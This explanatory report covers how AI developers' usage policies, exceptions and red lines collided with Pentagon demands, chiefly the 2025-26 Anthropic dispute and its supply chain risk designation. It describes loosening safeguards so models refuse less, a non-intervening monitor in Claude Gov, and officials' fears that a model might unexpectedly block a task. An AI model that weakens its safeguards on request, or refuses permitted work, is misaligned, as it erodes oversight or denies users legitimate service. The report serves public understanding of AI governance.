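# How AI Developers Should Handle State Security Demands That Conflict With Their Usage Policies

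## What is being asked for when a security agency's demand meets a usage policy?

A usage policy is an AI developer's published rules on what customers may not do with its models. Most of the rules cover things like fraud, malware and harassment, and most customers never have a reason to object to them. Military and intelligence agencies do, because their ordinary and often legal work includes building weapons and secretly tracking people, which developers' policies forbid.

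The question became pressing once security agencies started buying general-purpose models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War by the administration since September 2025) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Within eight months the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were in a dispute over two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop.

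### Rules, training and filters

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a detailed example. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The policy applies to everyone who sends input to the company's models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product. A user who breaks the rules risks a warning, slower service or loss of access.

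The rules bind because customers accept them by contract. In its March 2024 terms for customers of Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models, Anthropic (2024) made its usage policy part of the agreement, reserved the right to update it, and required customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. Anthropic described the policy as "a living document" in its *Usage policy update* (2025). Most businesses can accept that the seller may later change the rules, but an army that plans operations around a model has more reason to worry about it.

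A usage policy is a customer's promise about the purposes it will use a model for, but the response to any given request depends on technical safeguards. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, which are called trained refusals. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block or flag the ones that look dangerous. Trained refusals, classifiers and traffic monitoring together make up the safety stack, which works on the text of each message, usually with little information about who is asking or under what authority.

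A model's safeguards can block a request that the usage policy allows. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy, and it lets some of them, such as security researchers, apply for adjusted safeguards. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

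A model can also carry out a request that the policy forbids. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The District Court therefore called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" for military work.

### Four kinds of demand

A security agency, meaning any military, intelligence or other state body acting for national security, can want quite different things from a developer:

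- It can ask to buy the model on looser terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform.
- It can ask the developer to change the safeguards or train a special model. Google reportedly agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).
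- It can demand data about users. An intelligence service might, for instance, serve a developer with an order for the stored conversations of a suspected spy.
- It can use the law to compel help. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

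The present disputes are mainly about terms of sale and altered safeguards. Telephone companies, device makers and cloud providers have dealt with demands for data and legal compulsion for decades, and their experience supplies the precedents. A company can decline an offer to buy, but when it receives a valid legal order, it must either comply or go to court.

Looser terms and altered safeguards are easy to confuse because an agency often needs both. A permissive contract is of little use if the model still refuses the work, and the customer remains bound by the contract even if the model complies. Anthropic changed both. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised models that "refuse less" when handling classified information. Anthropic also loosened the usage policy that covered Pentagon work, which by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive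 cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but these permissions did not change whether the model would do those tasks.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted broad terms of use but wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It also criticised other developers for cutting back technical guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. Outsiders can therefore infer little about a developer's technical safeguards from concessions in its usage terms, or vice versa. A developer with a strict policy may have supplied a model with few working safeguards, and filters may still block some uses that a permissive contract allows.

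### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is for the developer to sign directly with the agency and run the service itself, as OpenAI does. Under its 2026 agreement, OpenAI operates the safety stack and deploys its models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field.

An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider whose services it already buys. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes Anthropic offering its models in Amazon Web Services marketplaces that meet government security standards. The provider is then an intermediary between the developer and the user. Under the 2024 terms for Google's Vertex, Anthropic received figures such as how much a customer used the models, but not the content of that use.

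The longest route runs through a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract and may build another firm's model into its own product. Claude ran on classified networks this way, as part of the Maven toolkit from the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense (2026). An analyst who uses such a tool may never deal with the model's developer, and the developer's rules reach the agency only if every intermediary passes them on. In Anthropic's case, even the promise to respect the usage policy came from intermediaries, which the District Court calls the Pentagon's "platform partners".

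These routes increasingly overlap. In May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight suppliers for its classified networks, including model developers such as OpenAI and Reflection as well as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which mainly rent out computing.

A classified network is a government computer network for secret material, and outsiders, including the model's developer, normally cannot see into it. On an ordinary commercial service, a developer's staff can look for patterns of misuse and suspend an account. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's role is largely limited to supplying the model. The company cannot read prompts, alter the model after deployment, or shut it down. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before approving.

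This leaves the developer dependent on what others tell it. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of its model. How much a developer can see varies by deployment. OpenAI maintains that its cloud-only design and security-cleared staff let it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits.

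### Lawful, and still forbidden

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the phrase into any contract for AI services. The wording varies between contracts. OpenAI's has "all lawful purposes", and Google's has "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware.

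Hegseth argued that military AI is a race in which delay does more harm than imperfect models do. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". The armed forces would still be bound by the Constitution, statutes and the law of war, and by the Pentagon's own directives until it changes them. The demand would remove the additional limits set by a supplier, which Hegseth said gave a private company a veto over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in part. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but held that a few uses were beyond what current models could do safely or could undermine democratic values.

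Developers call those few uses red lines, meaning uses they say they will not permit for any customer, whatever the customer's legal authority. Anthropic has refused to permit the Pentagon two such uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Most bans in a usage policy are weaker because the developer can grant an exception, which is written permission for a named kind of customer to do something the general policy forbids.

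Suppose an army engineering office asks Claude to fix a bug in a howitzer's fire-control software, which calculates where to point the barrel. An army may lawfully maintain its guns, but Anthropic's general usage policy forbids customers to use its models to develop software for operating weapons, explicitly including fire-control software. The request would therefore break the policy even if Claude readily wrote flawless code. An exception for weapons maintenance would permit the work, as would an any-lawful-use contract, though the contract would also permit much else.

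Now suppose the office wants the howitzer to choose its own targets and fire without an operator. This may also be lawful. The Congressional Research Service explains that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, sets out an approval process for such systems. But this is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to license. What counts as lawful can also change, because the directive is department policy, which the Pentagon can revise so long as it notifies the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use may therefore be agreeing to uses that nobody has yet authorised, unless its contract ties the term to the rules in force on the day of signing. OpenAI says its contract does this for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

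### The choices open to a developer

Faced with a request of this kind, a developer can refuse, grant an exception, accept any lawful use, or withdraw from the work.

A developer that refuses a demand is still willing to supply the agency, but only on its own terms, and the agency decides whether to accept them. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government designated it a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion that September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a month after the California court had ruled for the company. Anthropic has since sought a rehearing, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

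An exception lifts one of the policy's restrictions and leaves the rest in force. In 2024 Anthropic allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including warnings of possible military action, but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns and weapons design. The developer has to decide in advance which uses it can defend, and the agency has to ask again whenever its needs change.

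Accepting any lawful use spares both sides that negotiation, and it has become the common choice in the United States. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all agreed to such terms, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that accepts can still try to keep control of its safety stack or write its red lines into the same contract. OpenAI and Google have said the most about doing so, and they ended up with different degrees of control.

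A company can also withdraw from the work altogether. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited Bloomberg. About two months later, Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Companies also combine these responses, as Anthropic did in a single negotiation. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions, refused to drop the last two, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

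## Which exceptions have AI developers already written for governments?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened their rules on military or intelligence work. Anthropic and Meta kept their general bans but exempted particular state customers. OpenAI reworded its ban so that much lawful state work no longer fell under it, and later added exceptions. Google deleted its pledge against weapons and surveillance.

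### General bans with negotiated exceptions

Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence analysis dates from June 2024, when the company made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available to US government customers through Amazon. Its examples of permitted uses were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations.

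Whether the exception applied depended on the agency, the purpose and the model. It covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's scale of how dangerous its models are, so a more capable model would need a new decision. The purpose is harder to determine, because an analyst who works out where a foreign army is massing in order to warn diplomats has also produced much of what a targeting officer needs to know.

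More generally, the usage policy itself lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. An earlier version of the policy had the same clause. Under the clause, such a contract could relax any of the policy's bans, and Anthropic alone decides what is adequate. Government customers without such a contract must follow the general usage policy, as Anthropic's terms for federal customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft require.

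By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which went well beyond the 2024 announcement. Whether Anthropic had reversed its position on hacking depends on whether a lawful state operation counts as "malicious". That question mostly doesn't matter under the current general policy, which forbids access to a computer system without the owner's authorisation, something a foreign target will never give. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's terms contained the bans behind Anthropic's two red lines "at all times".

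Meta's exception was broader than Anthropic's because it depended only on who the user was, and not also on the task. The acceptable use policy for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, banned military, warfare and espionage uses. But in November 2024 Meta approved Llama for more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the move as an exception to the policy.

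Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that allowing this access appeared to violate Meta's own policy. The decision was legally compatible with the policy because a company can waive its own ban for customers it chooses. But anyone who read only the policy would have believed that Lockheed Martin could not use Llama for military work.

Meta also had little power to enforce the ban, because users run their own copies of a downloadable model. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on Llama 2. They intended it for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. The ban did not stop them, but it probably did deter American defence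 contractors, which have more to lose from breaching a licence, so an exception for a downloadable model mainly frees customers who would have obeyed the ban.

### Bans that leave lawful state work outside

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the second phrase, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The policy still banned using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the rewrite was meant to create universal principles that were easy to remember. He would not say whether the ban on harm ruled out all military use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*.

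OpenAI gave a practical reason for the change. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said the old policy had left it unclear whether such work counted as "military". This is a fair complaint, since a ban on military use would cover even an army's payroll office. But the new wording was also unclear about some military work. A customer could not tell from it whether OpenAI would object to planning a troop movement, for instance, which involves neither developing nor firing a weapon.

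OpenAI's surveillance rule had a similar gap. In September 2025 the company restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out that this may not cover monitoring that the law permits. Police with a warrant, for example, have authorisation. Anthropic's rule depended instead on the consent of the person being tracked, which a suspect would not give.

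Anthropic's restrictions had become a problem for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to a Gizmodo summary of Semafor's reporting. An administration official complained that the company was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies work. The complaint has some force, because a rule based on consent forbids tracking a murder suspect with a judge's warrant as well as a protester without one. Anthropic had reworded its law enforcement rules the month before, but said the change only clarified what it already allowed. It still permitted back-office and analytical work for the police.

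OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon uses the same technique as the company's monitoring rule. According to the text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, the agreement bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

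### Google's deleted pledge

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Unlike a usage policy, the pledge limited what Google itself would build or sell. Customers never had to accept it as a term of use, but employees and the public could hold the company to it. Now that the list is gone, Google can take on weapons or surveillance work without making an exception to its principles. Any special limits on a military customer have to come from the terms of each sale, and Google's classified 2026 agreement allows any lawful government purpose.

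### The wording in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's current policy. Both companies now combine general bans with exceptions for state customers, but the details differ.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, designing, modifying or testing weapons, and software for targeting or fire control | Bans weapons development, procurement or use |
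| Hacking | Bans access to systems without the owner's authorisation | Bans breaching or compromising another's system |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management and predictive policing | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation, and real-time biometric identification in public |
| Propaganda and censorship | Bans disinformation, fake personas and picking out content for a government to censor | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference; has no rule that names censorship |
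| Other national security work | Allows it if it breaks no other rule | Requires OpenAI's review and approval |
| Exceptions | By contract, for certain governmental customers | Case by case, for an approved partner, use and set of conditions |
| Uses that no exception may cover | Names none | Mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and evading the law or oversight |

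An army office that wants help with a training timetable can use Claude under the general policy, because Anthropic's rules concern how customers use a model and do not exclude any line of business. The same office would need OpenAI's approval before using its models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and the new version adds law enforcement.

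Anthropic's general bans also apply to foreign governments that have no exception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reported that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic responded by gathering its rules on such campaigns into one section.

The last row of the table matters most for exceptions. OpenAI requires every national security customer, including those with an exception, to respect the red lines in its separate *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't list any uses that stay prohibited under an exception. Its two red lines are in public statements and its terms for the Pentagon, so the company could abandon them without changing the usage policy.

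OpenAI's red lines are firmly established in its policy, but they leave many military uses open. Its principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or work on targeting, though they require "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. They also do not require a person to approve each action. Human judgement can consist of deciding in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long.

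The principles treat surveillance similarly. They rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis and monitoring, and specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. A large surveillance programme might therefore be allowed if it were authorised by statute and had some limits on its use. OpenAI now requires ordinary customers to have authorisation from the people whose information is at stake, which is close to Anthropic's consent rule. For an approved agency, the test seems to be whether the state has authorised and constrained the monitoring.

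### Exceptions the public cannot see

When a developer can lift parts of its policy by private contract, outsiders cannot tell which bans still apply to an intelligence agency. Anthropic's policy bans disinformation, for example, but readers cannot be sure that the ban holds for every government, and the policy does not commit the company to publishing exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic listed disinformation among the bans that remained. But its support page about exceptions gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of what it may allow, so there may be others.

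Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. The 2024 announcement would have been a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do with Claude by January 2026. The wider permissions appear in a court ruling only because the two sides' dispute went to court. A customer on good terms with its supplier might have left no such record.

OpenAI's record has gaps too. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the January 2024 revision as making the policy clearer and more service-specific, but does not mention that the revision removed the ban on military use. The public learned of the Pentagon's later request to OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" through The Intercept's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). That request concerned the model's behaviour, so even a complete list of exceptions to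 the usage policy might not have revealed it. None of these cases, though, involves a developer secretly permitting a use it had declared a red line.

Neither company appears to have answered the objection directly, but both have made relevant statements. In its February 2026 statement on the two uses it would not license, Anthropic argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The public can learn from the statement which uses Anthropic refuses even to the Pentagon, but less about other uses, such as censorship or weapons design. By the time it was published, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon.

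OpenAI relies more on process. It expects its decisions about particular agencies to build up "case law", and it promises to share these precedents within the company, so far as legal and security obligations allow. The comparison with common law is generous, because OpenAI does not promise to publish its decisions. Courts generally publish their judgments, which lets outsiders check whether similar cases are treated alike.

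OpenAI also holds that a private company is the wrong body to oversee government use of AI, and that public officials with the right authority and access should be able to oversee high-risk deployments. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published in August 2026, announced an initiative to help oversight bodies develop the expertise and tools they need. This is a reasonable way to handle work that nobody could safely publish, since a legislative committee can still examine it. But it depends on those bodies seeing the exceptions, and they need access as well as expertise to do that.

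Some details do need to stay secret, because disclosing that a particular agency was using a model against a particular network would warn the target. Naming a category of permitted use reveals much less. Anthropic announced its 2024 exception without naming any agency, and the broad permissions in its Pentagon terms now appear in a public court ruling. Developers could publish exceptions at that level of detail, with the date of each change, and still keep individual operations secret.

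## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic and the government agree on most of what happened between July 2025 and March 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the sequence as undisputed fact in its August 2026 order. The two sides disagree mainly about what Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting and why one of its executives asked about a military raid. The court's legal conclusions are less secure than its account of events, given the September appeals ruling that Defense News reported.

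### From trusted supplier to disputed contract

The Pentagon at first treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms contained its two red lines throughout.

In August 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including planning missile or bomb strikes. Michael thought such terms belonged in a contract with an insurance company, and he began renegotiating with every model supplier.

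That autumn, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic turned to GenAI.mil, which launched in December for some 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted lawful use for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. The ban on planning strikes may have been among them, since in February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. The company would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language about these two bans from 4 December to 4 March.

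Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made a compromise harder, because any special terms for Anthropic would now have departed from the secretary's written policy. The memorandum extended the Department of War's demand for terms allowing any lawful use from one platform to every contract through which the department buys AI services, with a deadline in early July. The order appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", next to a ban on models with ideological "tuning".

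### Why Anthropic kept two restrictions

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals on weapons came from its knowledge of the models' capabilities, edge cases and failure modes, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved might also be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered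 to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

In addition to his objection about reliability, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight because they cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops. Even a model that passed every accuracy test might therefore not have satisfied Anthropic.

Amodei's argument about surveillance concerned data about Americans that the government may already buy without a warrant. He argued that using AI to combine such records for mass surveillance is legal only because the law was written before AI could do this at scale, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent it. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that he made this point directly to Michael and complained that one Pentagon draft seemed to "completely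 remove our redlines".

Anthropic also worried that Claude, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a technical fault that engineers could in principle fix. But its main objection was to surveillance that worked as intended, and only a new law or a contract term could address that objection.

### Why the Pentagon wanted them gone

Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto was about who has authority to decide how the armed forces fight. He and Michael also had a practical argument against Anthropic's restrictions that depended less on who was right about AI.

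Michael based his practical case on scenarios he put to Anthropic during the talks. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night. People could not fight off that many, but an automated system could destroy them with a laser. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He also raised Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with interceptors in orbit, where software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys because no human could do so in time.

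By Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to make an exception for the drone swarm and was amenable on Golden Dome, but he objected to having to ask. He said he could not predict every exception that a department of three million people would need. A Pentagon official told Albergotti (2026), "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that another official complained of the grey area around what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. Officials also feared that Claude might unexpectedly block a task.

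A general exception for defensive weapons might have made the list of scenarios unnecessary, but Michael wrote in an email that the Pentagon does not separate weapons into defensive and offensive. Such a clause is hard to draft because software that can track and destroy an incoming aircraft could do the same to one that is flying away.

Michael's reply on surveillance was weaker. He said that domestic surveillance was the responsibility of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon, and that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. Neither point is evidence against Amodei's reading of the law. If the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance, a ban would hinder it little, except where officials cannot tell whether it covers ordinary intelligence work with purchased data. The Pentagon does use such data, including to build intelligence profiles.

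Michael also pointed out that the department already works under many restrictions, policies and safety tests. These limits are real, but some are easier to remove than a statute. Hegseth's January memorandum told Michael's own office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

Their dependence on Anthropic gave officials another reason. Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms, so that losing one would not stop an operation. Anthropic's terms therefore mattered beyond its own contract. The Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and one person involved told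 Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

### The phone call and the raid

Michael later accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If true, this would be far more serious than a dispute over two contract terms, because commanders would need approval from a company's staff to use a weapon.

The accusation goes back to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a red line. Albergotti described an exchange in early December about incoming hypersonic missiles. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to write an exception for missile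 defence into the contract.

An Anthropic spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of command apart from the usage policy.

That finding doesn't establish what anyone said during the negotiations, and someone at Anthropic may well have suggested a phone call as a stopgap. But drafts are better evidence of a negotiating position than memories of one remark, and Michael's evidence for an approval role was an offer to relax a restriction. His underlying complaint would still apply to any exception that a supplier decides case by case, since an officer with 90 seconds to act cannot wait for an answer.

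The other accusation was that Anthropic had questioned a past operation. The court order does not name the operation, but press accounts identify it as the Maduro raid, in which the military used Claude through Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Palantir alerted the Pentagon. Michael took the question as an attempt to get classified information and as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw its software.

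Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon and had raised nothing with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. The court had little evidence, and none of it showed whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the raid's legality, its morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

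There was probably an inquiry, but there is little sign of an objection. Michael's memorandum described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms, so even by his account the two restrictions had not blocked the operation he was worried about.

His alarm is still understandable. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him imagining that the software failed or refused during "the next fight like this one" and left troops at risk. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but it could decline to provide the next one, and the Pentagon had no replacement ready.

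### The ultimatum

The argument became public while private talks continued. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including by democracies. Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and unnamed officials briefed reporters on the talks. Michael came to believe that Anthropic was leaking to recruit OpenAI's researchers and attract customers who disliked President Trump. In their emails, both he and Amodei complained about the "noise".

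The private messages remained courteous, in the court's view, but made no progress. Michael told Amodei that the restrictions were "just not workable" and offered Anthropic one more chance to agree on principles.

On 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

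He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. He also raised the Defense Production Act as an alternative.

The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer on the night of 25 February. Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). On 26 February, Amodei published his refusal, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He preferred to keep supplying the Pentagon with both restrictions in place, but repeated the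 offer to help it switch to another provider and said Claude would stay available in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael responded by publicly calling Amodei a liar with a God complex.

### The directives and the last emails

President Trump did not wait for the deadline. He announced a government-wide ban on social media more than an hour before it expired. The government then took three further steps over the next week, which the District Court's order sets out:

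| Date | Step | What it required | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump's post | Every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Six months for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| 27 February, just over an hour later | Hegseth's post | Military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | None for contractors; Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months |
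| 3 March | Formal supply chain risk designation | Anthropic excluded from procurements involving national security systems | Immediate |
| 5 March | Removal order from the Pentagon's chief information officer | Anthropic's products out of all Pentagon systems, and the ban written into contracts with the defence industry | 180 days |

Hegseth's post went much further than the formal designation that followed. Read literally, the post barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The designation concerned what Anthropic could sell into national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

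Hegseth made a second designation on 3 March under a separate procurement statute, according to the judges' summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company received notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March.

Civilian agencies moved quickly to cut ties with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about how the measures would affect them. Ma reported on 7 March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping it identify potential targets.

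The Pentagon's written justification came after the announcement. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had told the department to make the designation. He argued that the dispute with Anthropic had gone from a manageable negotiation to an unacceptable threat. He cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, the alleged approval role, its hostility in the press and its questions about the operation. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war.

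Two days later, on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Hegseth had already signed the designation, and Anthropic received the letter announcing it that day.

The court found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company. The Pentagon's position has some logic, since Michael had named the contract terms as one source of the risk, and a signed agreement would have removed those terms. But a new contract would have done little to reassure anyone who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. It seems more likely that officials still wanted Claude and were using the designation at least partly to pressure the company.

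Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that some people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed the two sides had been very close to a deal. It is hard to see what wording both would have accepted, because Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses". On the day of Michael's email, The Information, a technology news site, published a memo in which Amodei had told his staff that much of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's messaging about their new agreement was "just straight up lies". By 5 March, Michael was giving Pirate Wires his account of why the talks had failed.

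## What did the developers that signed agree to, and would their stated limits hold?

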